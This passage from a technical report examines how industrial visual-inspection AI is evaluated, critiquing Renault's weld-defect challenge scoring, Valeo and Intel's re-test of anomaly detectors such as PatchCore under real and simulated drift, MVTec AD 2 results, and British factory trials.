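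*Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* (Chen and Zeng, 2026) applied the matrix to real networks. The test set had 4,452 sound and 100 defective welds, and sending all of them to the operator would cost about 20.5 per weld. Chen and Zeng fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image network, in two ways. With ordinary training, the network found about half the defects and cost 33.85 per weld, more than sending every weld to the operator. Giving the rare defects extra weight in training raised the share found to 91% and cut the cost to 7.49 per weld.

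Choosing by accuracy would have led to the wrong network here too. The published costs and detection rates imply that the ordinary network raised about 8 false alarms and the weighted one about 70, which gives accuracies of about 98.7% and 98.2%.

Neither network could answer UNKNOWN in that comparison. When Chen and Zeng let the networks choose the cheapest of the three answers by the formulas above, the ordinary network's cost fell from 33.85 to 9.44, but the weighted network's rose from 7.49 to 9.15. The rule works only if the network's probabilities are right, and weighting the defects had made them less reliable. Conformal prediction did better. It sets a score threshold using welds of known state that the developers keep out of training. If exactly one verdict passes the threshold, the component gives that verdict, and otherwise it answers UNKNOWN. With this method the weighted network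 cost 5.28 per weld, the lowest in the study at the challenge's own prices, though still more than five times the cost of a component without errors.

Ordinary conformal prediction uses one threshold for all welds. Since about 98% of welds are sound, it can reach its target on average while doing badly on the defects, so Chen and Zeng also tried a separate threshold for each class. The separate thresholds helped little or not at all with the challenge's costs, but when the study made UNKNOWN ten times as costly, they cut the cost of the ordinary network from 23.36 to 15.58. That stress test is hard to apply to Renault because it left the cost of a wrong KO at 30. Calling a doubtful weld KO therefore always cost less than calling it UNKNOWN, although the operator has to look at the weld in both cases.

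The study also assumes the operator's verdict is reliable, although the European Trustworthy AI Foundation lists human error among the reasons for automating the check. If the operator missed one defect in 20, that would add about 33,000 to the 205,000 for reviewing everything.

### Six scores and one total

The organisers combined the cost with other measurements. They computed a score between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes, rescaled the scores and took a weighted mean:

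| Attribute | Weight | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Cost and F1 on a fifth of the dataset, with a deduction for slow answers |
| Robustness | 0.25 | F1 on images with added blur, altered light, rotation or shift |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | AUROC for telling unusable images from usable ones |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Whether the stated probabilities match the error rates, and whether using them lowers the cost |
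| Generalisation | 0.05 | Cost and F1 on types of weld absent from the training images |
| Drift | 0.05 | Cost, and detection of unusable images, as a disturbance slowly grows |

A weighted mean lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. A component that scored zero on both new types of weld and drift could still reach 90 out of 100. The announcement also promised to measure how well a component explains its verdicts, for instance by showing where the defect is, but none of the six attributes covers this.

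The cost matrix has less influence than its prominence suggests. It supplies 40% of the performance score, which makes up 30% of the total, so its direct share through performance is about 12%, with small additions from the other attributes. The rest of the performance score was at first precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct. If KO counts as positive, precision takes no account of missed defects, and a component that flagged only the single most obvious defect would score 1. On 13 June 2025 the organisers replaced precision with F1:

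$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of defects found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of defects missed. F1 does count misses, but it gives them the same weight as false alarms. For the component that misses 11 defects and raises no false alarms, F1 is 0.97. For the one that finds every defect at the price of 219 false alarms, it is 0.67. The cost matrix puts them in the opposite order, at 42,000 and 16,000. Since robustness depends on F1 alone, a quarter of the total score rests on a measure that disagrees with the operating costs.

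For monitoring, the component gives each image a number, and 1 or more means that the image lies outside the ODD. The organisers score these numbers by AUROC, and they confirm in the challenge's *FAQ* that the cut-off at 1 plays no real part in the evaluation. A component that gave every clear image 0.1 and every unusable image 0.2 would therefore get a perfect score without flagging anything. The test set is also easier than a production line would be, because half its images are unusable and the organisers chose images that people find unambiguous. When a participant asked about a very dim photograph, the organisers replied that it lay near the boundary and was hard to classify, but the operator most needs the component to be right on such photographs.

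For the calibration part of uncertainty, the protocol gives defective welds a weight of 0.8 in its text but 0.2 in its formula, which would make a score hard to reproduce.

### An average across severities

To measure robustness, the organisers take a subset of the test images, apply a disturbance at increasing strengths and compute F1 at each. The score $r$ for a disturbance is the area under the curve of F1 against strength, and the four areas combine into

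$$I_{\text{rob}} = 0.3\,r_{\text{blur}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{light}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{rotation}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{shift}}.$$

The area under a curve, divided by its width, is the curve's average height. Suppose a component scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60 at four strengths of blur. Its average is 0.875, the same as if it had scored 0.875 at every strength. (The trapezoidal rule gives the two end points half weight, which would raise the figure to 0.903.) Someone who sees only the average cannot tell that the component is nearly useless on the blurriest images.

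The loss in the total score is also small. Raising the 0.60 to 0.95 would raise the blur score by 0.0875. With weights of 0.3 for blur and 0.25 for robustness, the component would gain about 0.7 points out of 100 before rescaling. A team with a month left could probably gain points more easily elsewhere.

Heavy blur is presumably rarer than light blur on most lines, so an average over strengths does not estimate average performance in use. It would be the right summary if every strength were equally common in production and the buyer cared only about the total number of errors. An ODD implies adequate performance under each permitted condition, and the minimum over strengths is a closer measure of that. The minimum corresponds to $R_{\text{cond}}$ from the first section.

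The minimum has drawbacks, though. The test subset contains few defects, so one or two verdicts can shift the score at a given strength, and the minimum is then the unluckiest result. The organisers also increase the blur until a person can no longer see the weld. Every component fails at that end of the range, so a plain minimum would not separate good components from bad. The minimum is useful only if somebody first decides where the range ends. Publishing F1 at every strength, with the number of defects behind it, would avoid the choice between the two summaries.

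Each of the four curves follows a single disturbance, so none includes an image that is both dim and slightly blurred, as a longer exposure on a vibrating line would produce. The organisers also fix the strengths in advance instead of searching for the most harmful one. They could not have run most of the attacks from the previous section because, as *How to build your AI component* explains, they treat each entry as a black box and see only its outputs. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, only Square Attack can work with outputs alone. Omitting such attacks is reasonable for Renault, since nobody has suggested that someone is tampering with the photographs. But the protocol would not detect a component that fails at one particular angle between two tested ones.

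### Test ranges and the written conditions

The protocol states that the added disturbances stay within the ODD. A comparison with the announcement shows otherwise:

| Condition | Written ODD | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° |
| Shift | 5 mm, about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels in each direction of the image, along one diagonal |
| Light | 60 to 140 lumens | Darker and brighter until a person cannot see the weld |
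| Blur | Variable, no limit | Stronger until a person cannot see the weld |

The rotation test covers too wide a range. For two thirds of that range, the component should return UNKNOWN under the written ODD. A component with an F1 of 0.97 up to 10° and 0.60 beyond would be excellent within the ODD but have a rotation score of about 0.72. A component that followed the ODD and returned UNKNOWN at 25° would probably lose marks as well, because F1 rewards finding the defect.

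The shift test goes up to 20 pixels, a fifth of the range it should cover. A component could fail completely at 60 pixels, well inside the ODD, and still get full marks. The organisers use the same 20 pixels for images of 1920 × 1080 and 960 × 540, so if both show the same area, the test represents about twice the physical movement on the smaller images. Some of the photographs will already contain natural shifts, and the test adds its 20 pixels to these. The real coverage is therefore somewhat better than the table implies, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

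For light and blur, the organisers write in the *FAQ* that an image leaves the ODD when a human can no longer see the weld, and that the measured blur and brightness values supplied with the dataset are unrelated to the ODD. This criterion is sensible for a system that assists a human inspector, but it is hard to check automatically on the line. The figure in lumens is of little help, because lumens measure the light a lamp gives off and cannot be read from a photograph.

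The protocol has two ODDs, one defined numerically and the other by whether the weld is sufficiently visible. A weld turned by 25° is outside the numerical ODD but, if the picture is sharp, inside the other. Before Renault could use a robustness score to accept a component, its engineers would have to choose one of the two ODDs and test up to its limits.

### From 30 to 85

The competition ran from 17 March to 17 August 2025. The total score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions, according to *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) by the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit that now maintains the methods and tools from Confiance.ai. CEA-List, a French public research institute, reports in *Awards and distinctions* (2025) that it took third place.

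The organisers' own reference points help to interpret the 85. They invented answers for imaginary components and adjusted the scale until the scores looked sensible. A component with 2.5% to 5% classification errors, and 5% errors in spotting unusable images, gets about 90. One that always answers UNKNOWN gets about 10, and one that always answers OK gets a very low score. The best entry is therefore a little below what the organisers call a good solution. It is unclear how many defects it missed, because the association published only the total. The reference points don't help with that, because their error rates don't separate missed defects from false alarms. A component that always answers OK misses every defect, yet its error rate is only 2.2%.

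Part of the rise may come from the scoring rather than the components. IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allowed adjustments to the formula only until the competition period began on 14 April, but the June changes, including the switch to F1 and the rescaling, came in the middle of that period. A 30 from April and an 85 from August may therefore not be on the same scale. Teams could also submit five times a day and see the total each time, so they could tune their components to the organisers' images, and the terms do not provide for fresh images in the final ranking. The components may still have improved, and the organisers had reason to fix a formula that was not working, but a manufacturer should not treat the 55 points as a measured gain in reliability.

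The European Trustworthy AI Foundation has since published a larger version of the task, with about 114,000 images of 12 types of seam. About 1,600 of the images (1.4%) show defects. The cost criterion is now the gain in euros over the existing system, which is an improvement because it measures what Renault would save. The ODD is unchanged. At a defect rate of 1.4% and the old prices, always answering OK would cost 424,000 per 10,000 welds, and always answering UNKNOWN would cost 203,000, so even the comparison between trivial components depends on the defect rate.

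Under the new description, a defective weld must also never be classed as OK, though a later passage requires only that such errors be minimised. Testing cannot show that a component that sometimes answers OK will never pass a defective weld. The section on machine-safety certification covers how low a failure rate a few hundred defects can support. Experts and operators labelled the images. If an operator missed a defect when labelling, a component that finds it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

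### The procedure behind the protocol

Confiance.ai also developed a general procedure for testing robustness, which Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe step by step. It starts from a requirement of a particular form: the largest deviation in the component's behaviour that the user will tolerate at a stated strength of disturbance. With $K(\delta)$ for the chosen performance measure at strength $\delta$, one can write it as

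$$K(0)-K(\delta_0)\le\tau,$$

where $\delta_0$ is the stated strength and $\tau$ the tolerance. The engineer then gathers what the test needs to know, such as the type of task, the type of data and the kind of disturbance, and picks a tool that suits them. The tool disturbs the test images and measures performance, and the engineer compares the result with performance on the original images.

Suppose a component finds 95% of defects on undisturbed images, the tolerance is 3 points and the stated strength is a rotation of 10°. If it finds 93% at 10°, it meets the requirement. If it finds 91%, slightly too few, the engineer reduces the angle until the loss is within 3 points and reports that angle. If it finds 60%, the engineer stops and reports failure, because further testing is not worthwhile. Awadid and Robert also allow the engineer to keep reducing the angle towards zero regardless of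 the threshold, to show more fully the range in which the component is robust.

This procedure suits an acceptance decision much better than an area under a curve. The result is an angle or a blur level, which an engineer can compare directly with the ODD, and good performance at 2° cannot make up for a failure at 10°. However, the procedure does not define the difference between "slightly" and "significantly" too large. It also measures loss relative to the component's own starting point, so a component that finds 70% of defects on clean images and 69% on rotated ones passes easily. The requirement needs a minimum $K(\delta_0)$ as well as a tolerance.

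A less obvious problem is that a pass at 10° ends the test. That is safe only if performance falls steadily as the disturbance grows, which is not always the case. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts from industrial sensor data and found that removing more of the data sometimes improved the forecast, because the signals were periodic. A weld classifier might likewise do worse at 5° than at 10°. Testing smaller disturbances takes little extra work once the tool is running.

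AIMOS, one of the tools the programme supplies, uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs receive suitably related outputs. For example, a photograph of a weld and a slightly blurred copy should get the same verdict, and the tester can check that without knowing whether the weld is sound. AIMOS can imitate blur from a vibrating camera, noise from electronics, or dead rows of pixels from a failing sensor. Other tools measure the drop in accuracy under synthetic corruptions, add noise to time series, or show results in a graphical interface. Another runs the adversarial attack PGD and two older attacks from the ART library. ART's version of APGD did so badly on AttackBench that a reassuring result from this tool would need a second check.

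CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes how the developers of the AIMOS software used it on photographs of rear-axle welds from Renault. They generated images of decreasing quality within preset limits and ranked several models by how stable their answers remained. Renault planned to integrate the software into its quality control. In a second case, from the aircraft maker Airbus, they tested 45 small networks that choose avoidance manoeuvres for drones. Mirror-image approaches should lead to mirror-image manoeuvres. By this standard, 42 of the networks were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60% to 70% stable.

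A component can be stable without being correct. One that classifies every weld as OK is perfectly stable under any blur, and would rank first in a comparison based only on stability. Testers therefore also need the labelled defects, even though metamorphic testing doesn't require them.

Details of how the procedure performed in the factory are not public. Awadid and Robert report that the programme evaluated it on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual industrial control, but that confidentiality prevents them from sharing the details. They add that feedback from the companies led to improvements in AIMOS. IRT SystemX described the Renault case as the first end-to-end evaluation of the method, but gave no detection rates, tolerances or acceptance decision. Outsiders can examine the procedure and the competition, but cannot learn whether Renault's quality managers changed their minds.

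### Multiplying instead of averaging

The forecasting study by Windmann and colleagues faced the same problem of turning many disturbances into one number, and solved it differently. Its models predict the next 30 readings of a set of sensors from the previous 90. The researchers disturbed a tenth of the sensors in up to ten ways, including drift, noise, missing data and sudden spikes, with a severity $s$ that rises from 0 to 1. For a disturbance $d$, the score is

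$$R_d=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\mu_0+\varepsilon}{\mu_d(s)+\varepsilon}\,ds\right],$$

where $\mu_0$ is the forecast error on the original data, $\mu_d(s)$ the error on the disturbed data and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the disturbance did no harm. The overall score is the product of all the $R_d$.

The researchers considered using an average or a minimum instead of the product, but an average might dilute a complete failure under one disturbance, and a minimum would ignore gradual losses under the others. If four disturbances scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the average would be 0.875, the minimum 0.60 and the product 0.54. The product penalises the bad case, but it also falls with each added disturbance that scores below 1. Ten scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.60, the same as nine perfect scores and a single 0.60, so a buyer could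 not tell from the product alone whether a component had one serious weakness or ten slight ones. The score for each disturbance is also still an average over severities, as at Renault.

Windmann and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models of nine designs on six datasets. DLinear, a simple linear one, had the lowest forecast error on undisturbed test data, 0.26, and the lowest robustness score, 0.28. The LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next, had the highest robustness score, 0.64, but its error was 0.50, nearly twice DLinear's. The scores varied widely between datasets (standard deviations 0.25 and 0.34), so the ranking could well change on another plant's data.

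The LSTM's lead should also be interpreted with care because the score, like the Confiance.ai procedure, compares each model's error under a disturbance with its own error without it. A model whose error rises from 0.25 to 0.50 gets a ratio of 0.50, while one whose error rises from 0.50 to 0.60 gets 0.83, even though the first still forecasts better under the disturbance. The error under each disturbance is more useful than the ratio for choosing a model.

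Some of the same researchers, working with the engineering company Siemens and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, later moved away from the single number. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard document to accompany an industrial model. It should contain a written ODD, stress tests aligned with it, curves of performance against severity, and a list of the scenarios in which the model does worst, each related to the ODD. An aggregated score can still replace the curves. The researchers tried the card on a simulated penicillin fermentation and found that most of the work was organising the data and scenarios at the start. They also caution that a card alone would not satisfy the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. For Renault's welds, such a card would list, for each seam, the blur, light, angle and shift within the ODD at which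 the component misses the most defects.

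## Defect detection at Valeo: leading methods re-tested on production data

Renault could give competitors 500 photographs of bad welds. Many factories have far fewer, because a line that works well produces few defects and new kinds appear later. Developers therefore often train an inspection model only on good parts and have it flag whatever looks different. This is called anomaly detection. Papers usually describe the training as unsupervised, although somebody must first confirm that the parts are good.

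In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), engineers at the French car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel re-tested the leading methods on images from real production. One of these methods, PatchCore, shows why the approach appeals to manufacturers and where it fails.

### A memory of good parts

PatchCore does not train a network. It uses one that has already learned to recognise everyday photographs and reads the signals in the network's middle layers. These give a list of numbers for each small patch of the image, and patches that look alike get similar lists. PatchCore stores the lists from good parts in a memory bank and drops near-duplicates (Valeo and Intel kept a tenth). It then compares every patch of a new part with the closest entry in the bank. Leaving out a small correction for unusual entries, the part's score is

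$$s(x)=\max_{p}\ \min_{m\in M}\ \lVert \phi_p(x)-m\rVert,$$

where $\phi_p(x)$ is the list for patch $p$ of image $x$ and $M$ is the bank. Suppose every patch of a good connector housing lies within 0.4 of some entry, and a scratched patch lies 1.7 from its nearest. The scratched housing scores 1.7, and a threshold of 1.0 rejects it. The distances also form a map that shows the operator where to look.

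Much of the appeal is that a new product needs only photographs of good examples. But PatchCore detects defects only by their unfamiliarity, so it may overlook a missing screw if the bare surface beneath resembles a patch already in the bank. Baitieva and colleagues call such faults logical defects, as opposed to structural ones such as cracks. The opposite error is to flag something new but harmless. *NFAD* (2026) explains that a change of light, background or camera moves the signals of good parts away from those the detector learned, so the change itself looks like a defect.

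### From 99.9% to 88.0%

Most researchers in the field compare methods on MVTec AD, a 2019 dataset of 15 kinds of product and surface, whose makers damaged the objects by hand in a laboratory. The best methods score above 99.9% image AUROC on it. Baitieva and colleagues tested eleven models on nine other datasets covering 50 product categories, 25 of which have defects from real production. Valeo's dataset, VAD, has 5,000 images of one product, with more than 20 types of defect.

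The researchers also avoided some practices that inflate published scores. Many developers check the test score throughout training and publish the best one, which means they use the test data to choose the model. Some crop the margins of each image, which removes false alarms there but would also hide any defect near the edge. Baitieva and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance, kept the whole image, reduced every image to 256 × 256 pixels and gave most models the same pre-trained network.

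PatchCore came first on VAD with an AUROC of 88.0%. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.1% for it on MVTec AD. GLASS, a 2024 method that learns to separate good parts from artificial defects, scored 79.2% on VAD, compared with about 99.9% on MVTec AD. Baitieva and colleagues suspect that methods built on artificial defects do poorly on VAD because its real defects are more complex.

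SimpleNet, another recent method, scored 68.4% on VAD after the full 160 rounds of training. When the researchers stopped its training at the best point on a held-out tenth of the training data, which included real defects, it needed 12 rounds and scored 82.5%. Some of SimpleNet's low score therefore comes from training for too long, though a factory without defective images could not have chosen the stopping point this way. Other variations raised the best score only slightly. Doubling the image width and height took PatchCore to 88.7%, and the better of two methods that also learned from 1,000 defective images reached 89.0%.

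The fall in scores seems to depend at least as much on the difficulty of the parts and defects as on whether the photographs come from a laboratory or a factory. On MVTec LOCO, whose defects also come from a laboratory, the best of the eight methods in the main comparison reached 84.3%, below the best on VAD. On BTAD, which comes from industrial inspection systems, PatchCore reached 95.5%. *ReinAD* (Wang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large gap between benchmark scores and industrial practice. Buyers can therefore learn very little from a method's MVTec AD score about how it will perform on a different product.

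### Good parts that nobody has to look at

Baitieva and colleagues also report a measure that is closer to what a factory pays for. PG2, short for "presorted good at 2%", is the share of good parts that the detector clears when the threshold lets 2% of the defective parts through:

$$\text{PG2}=P\big(s(x)<t \mid x\text{ good}\big),\quad\text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } P\big(s(x)<t\mid x\text{ defective}\big)=0.02.$$

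On VAD, with figures in per cent:

| Method | What it treats as a sign of a defect | AUROC | PG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | A patch unlike any stored one | 88.0 | 16.5 |
| MMR | An area that differs from the network's reconstruction of a good part | 87.6 | 27.6 |
| RD4AD | Signals that a second network, trained on good parts, cannot reproduce | 84.7 | 20.1 |
| MSFlow | Signals that are improbable for a good part | 84.4 | 26.6 |
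| GLASS | Resemblance to artificial defects | 79.2 | 10.3 |

PatchCore scored 88.0% and had a PG2 of 16.5%. The detector therefore clears 165 of every 1,000 good parts, and the operator still has to inspect the other 835.

This can happen, for example, with a test set of 1,000 good parts and 50 defective ones, of which one (2%) may be missed. Detector A scores 45 of the defective parts above every good part, but the other five have faint defects and score above only the same 150 good parts. Its AUROC is (45 × 1 + 5 × 0.15)/50, or 0.915. To catch at least four of those five, its threshold must be so low that it clears only the 150 good parts, a PG2 of 15%. Detector B scores all 50 defective parts above the same 900 good parts and below the other 100. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.90, but its PG2 is 90%.

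A few faint defects barely affect AUROC, which averages over pairs of good and defective parts, but they almost entirely determine PG2. A detector that ranks 3% of the defects below every good part can have an AUROC of 0.97 and a PG2 of zero. Real detectors can also rank differently on the two metrics. On VAD, PatchCore beats MMR by 0.4 points of AUROC, but MMR would spare the operator from checking about two thirds more good parts.

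The value of a detector with a PG2 of 16.5% depends on how much errors cost. With the costs and defect rate of Renault's challenge, using such a detector would cost about 9% less than reviewing every weld, because the cost of missed defects would offset much of the saving on reviews.

PG2 has weaknesses too. The study sets the threshold using the test labels, but a factory has to set it beforehand. If the factory has 100 defective parts to set it with, the threshold depends on the two or three with the faintest defects. PG2 also pools all defect types, and VAD has more than 20. A detector could therefore miss every example of a type that makes up 2% of the defects and still get a perfect PG2.

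### Simulated and real drift

Baitieva and colleagues tested what happens when the images change after training, which they call data drift. To simulate drift, they altered each test image from VAD, BTAD and part of a third dataset, Real-IAD, in one or two random ways. They used blur or noise to imitate a poor or moving camera, changed colours or shadows to imitate different light, and a small rotation, crop or change of perspective to imitate a displaced camera.

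For real drift they used AeBAD, a set of photographs of aero-engine blades. Its makers, in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023), built it because existing anomaly-detection datasets had no such difference between training and test images. They changed the actual background, lighting and camera angle. The results, as image AUROC in per cent:

| Method | Three datasets, undisturbed | Same, simulated drift | Blades, no drift | Blades, real drift |
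|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

Simulated drift lowered several detectors' scores almost to 50%, the level of random guessing, and RD4AD's PG2 fell from 44.7% to 2.0%. Real drift lowered the scores of the three least affected detectors, MMR, RD4AD and PatchCore, by only 1.6 to 3.7 points. The other five lost between 4.8 and 17.1 points, with GLASS and MSFlow each losing more than ten.

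The results give little evidence that simulated drift can help a manufacturer choose a detector. RD4AD came last of the eight under simulated drift and second under real drift. The drops in AUROC under the two kinds of drift have a rank correlation of about 0.4, which could easily be chance with only eight detectors. MMR's first place under real drift deserves some discount, because the paper that introduced MMR also introduced the blade dataset. Since the simulated and real changes affected different products, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the kind of disturbance from the effect of the kind of part.

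The scoring also differed, which may explain a good deal. In the simulated test, every image got its own random disturbance, and one AUROC covered the whole mixture. For the blades, the researchers averaged the results for the three types of change. Suppose a detector gives good parts a score of 1 and defective parts a score of 3, and blur adds 4 to either. Among blurred images, the scores are 5 and 7, so the detector still separates good from defective parts perfectly. But if half the good images and half the defective ones are blurred, a blurred good part (5) outranks a sharp defective one (3), and the AUROC over the mixture is 0.75.

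The right way to calculate AUROC depends on whether the factory can reset its threshold when the light changes. If the threshold is fixed, a change of light that raises every score produces a burst of false alarms, and an AUROC calculated separately for each condition doesn't reflect this. If the plant can reset it, an AUROC calculated across all conditions together is too pessimistic. Baitieva and colleagues suggest also using the detectors' high scores to notice drift.

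Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) warn in *Robust AD* that synthetic transformations often fail to capture the complexity of real variation. Their dataset, RobustAD, contains photographs with controlled real changes in conditions such as light, pose and background. They score a detector by its average relative drop, the share of its performance under the training conditions that it loses when conditions change. As in the forecasting study by Windmann and colleagues, a relative measure can favour a model that performs worse under drift. On the blades, PatchCore lost about 2% of its AUROC and MMR about 3.5%, yet MMR still scored more than 11 points higher under drift.

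Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, add a second reason for caution, taken from RobustAD. Training a model on the same artificial disturbances that the test uses leaks the test into the training. In a simulation on MVTec LOCO, they left each test image unchanged, darkened it or made it appear from further away. Two of the strongest detectors of logical defects lost accuracy, with CSAD falling from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD from 96.4% to 62.3%. Their own classifier, trained on good images and artificially edited faulty ones without any darkening or zooming, went from 93.2% to 92.5%. They make no claim about real changes of light or position.

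On this evidence, simulated disturbances work best as an easy way to find weaknesses that engineers then check with the real lamp and camera. The simulation may exaggerate a weakness, and a good simulated score gives little assurance that a method is robust.

### New light on MVTec AD 2

Comparisons between datasets can also exaggerate the effect of drift. Han and colleagues cite a drop in PatchCore's AUROC from 99.1% on MVTec AD to 71.0% on the blades, and note that the gap mixes drift with differences in parts and defects. The Valeo study suggests that drift explains little of the gap, since PatchCore reached only 71.9% on blades photographed without drift.

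MVTec AD 2, the successor to MVTec AD, avoids this mixture because it shows the same scenes under regular and varied light. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) explain in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the best methods often differed by less than one percentage point on the older datasets, too little for a meaningful comparison. The new dataset has more than 8,000 images of eight products, with transparent and overlapping objects, good parts that vary widely, and tiny defects. Every product appears under at least four lighting conditions. MVTec keeps the answers for two test sets, one under familiar light and one under a mixture of familiar and new light, only on its server, so developers cannot tune their models on these sets.

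On MVTec AD 2, the best methods that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tried averaged below 60% AU-PRO, which measures how well a detector locates defects. AU-PRO averages the share of each defect that the detector marks and tracks that average as the threshold loosens. The calculation stops when 5% of defect-free pixels are false alarms, whereas older benchmarks allowed 30%. *Reproducing INP-Former* illustrates the added difficulty for whole images. The same detector design, retrained for each dataset, had an image AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2.

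Two annual challenges have used the dataset. They rank entries by pixel F1, which treats each pixel as a verdict and therefore requires the developer to commit to a threshold. The following scores, in per cent, come from the hidden sets:

| Method | Familiar light | Mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| *SuperAD*, 2025 entry | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| ISVL, best of 2025 | 53.8 | 51.4 |
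| SuperADD, 2026 entry | 57.4 | 54.4 |

The 2026 figures come from *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026). Its detector, like *SuperAD*, builds on PatchCore and uses a newer pre-trained network and a memory bank. It also varies the brightness of the training images by up to 20% to imitate changes in exposure. Much of the gap between PatchCore and the later detectors probably comes from the threshold. By AU-PRO, which needs no threshold, PatchCore reached 41.9% under familiar light with larger images, against 60.5% for SuperAD. That gap is far smaller than the one between 3.7 and 47.8 with a threshold.

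The 2025 threshold for SuperAD came from labelled test images, separately for each product. Under the 2026 rules, a detector must use the same design and settings for all products, and Roming and colleagues set the threshold using held-back training images of good parts. The improvement over 2025 is small but more important than its size suggests, because a plant that has only good parts could set up the detector the same way.

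Under new lighting, the best entries scored only two to three points lower on average, but SuperADD's score on cans fell from 11.6% under familiar light to 0.4% under mixed light. Its score on fabric fell only from 88.5% to 86.1%. Roming and colleagues also report that SuperADD often overlooks missing pieces, very thin scratches and a single hair in fruit jelly. For a maker of canned food, the score on cans is more relevant than the overall 54.4%.

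### New fabric, new material, bright light

*Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026), from HVM Catapult, a British network of manufacturing research centres, describes three tests in Britain. They went beyond benchmark images to components meant for particular factories.

One centre, the AMRC, tested PatchCore on woven composite fabrics, which manufacturers of aircraft, cars and wind turbines use for strength at low weight. The image AUROC was 96%. The pixel AUROC, which compares the detector's map with the true position of the defects, was about 81%. Pixel AUROC tends to be high because almost all pixels are free of defects, so 81% is a weaker result than it appears. For example, INP-Former had a pixel AUROC of 88.0% on MVTec AD 2 but an AU-PRO of only 26.7%. The AMRC concluded that the detector might be classifying images correctly because of background noise or flaws in the image rather than the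 defects.

The testers then showed the detector new examples of acceptable fabric, and it performed very poorly. They give no figure for this failure, but it is unsurprising given the formula for $s(x)$, because patches of a different weave have no close neighbour in the bank even if they have no defects. According to HVM Catapult, an ordinary change of material batch could have set off mass false alarms and stopped production. A test set drawn from the original batch could not have revealed this problem, so a detector can have it and still reach an AUROC of 96%.

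The AMRC recommends retraining on each new kind of good material before it reaches the line. It also suggests that operators review scores near the threshold and add false alarms to the memory bank. However, any defect that an operator mistakes for a false alarm then becomes an example of a good part, and Baitieva and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain defect types. In their own experiment, replacing 4% of the good training images with defective ones reduced PatchCore's AUROC only from 89.2% to 87.3%, but reduced its AU-PRO from 91.4% to 81.9%.

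Han and colleagues propose a correction that takes less work. Someone confirms that up to eight parts from the new lot are good. For each position in the image, the software finds the directions in which these parts' signals differ and removes them from all later comparisons. With eight parts, PatchCore's image AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the blades. The correction could also hide a defect whose signal lies in one of the removed directions.

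Training on labelled defects does not avoid the problem of new materials. The National Composites Centre tested a non-destructive testing tool that had learned from labelled defects to find flaws inside composite parts from ultrasound echoes. Its developers could show that it responded to the echo peaks that defects cause, as a human inspector would, but it still failed on anything other than the particular composite ply used in its training. A physically sensible explanation of the tool's results on one material was therefore not evidence that it would work on another.

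The last case is a camera system from the defence and aerospace company Thales that checks whether bolts are in place. The National Manufacturing Institute Scotland found that the system's performance fell by 83% in bright light, by 26% with overexposure and by 28% at normal contrast. It fell by 98% at normal sharpness, which suggests that the detector had learned mostly from blurred images. The combined score for consistency across conditions, which includes these results, was still 81%.

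The institute also attacked the bolt detector. Random noise and a small adversarial patch did no harm, but PGD, the stepwise attack described in the section on RobustBench, lowered accuracy by 33.3% to 66.7%. Those figures are so close to one third and two thirds that the test may have covered only a handful of images. The failures under light and sharpness are stronger support for the verdict that the system was not safe for production, because they need no attacker. The system's documentation scored 90% for completeness but gives no permitted range for lighting, exposure or contrast, so a user could not tell from it whether the bright light that made the detector fail was inside its ODD.

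## Bosch's search for the worst subgroup within normal operation

Testers found the Thales bolt detector's weakness in bright light because lighting was one of the conditions they varied. Some components fail only under a combination of conditions, such as a small orange car seen from behind in snow. If the combination is rare, these failures barely change the average score. If nobody has labelled the test images by condition, the failures also look like unrelated mistakes.

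*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a systematic error as a subgroup that a classifier is likely to get wrong and whose members share a feature that people can recognise. Without the requirement of a shared feature, the worst subgroup would be all the images that the model gets wrong, which would not help an engineer.

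Researchers at the German engineering company Bosch wanted to test image classifiers on subgroups so rare that a collection of photographs may contain no example of them. Their method, PromptAttack, generates the missing images from written descriptions. In 2023 they applied it to publicly available classifiers, not to a Bosch product.

### From a list of conditions to a ranking

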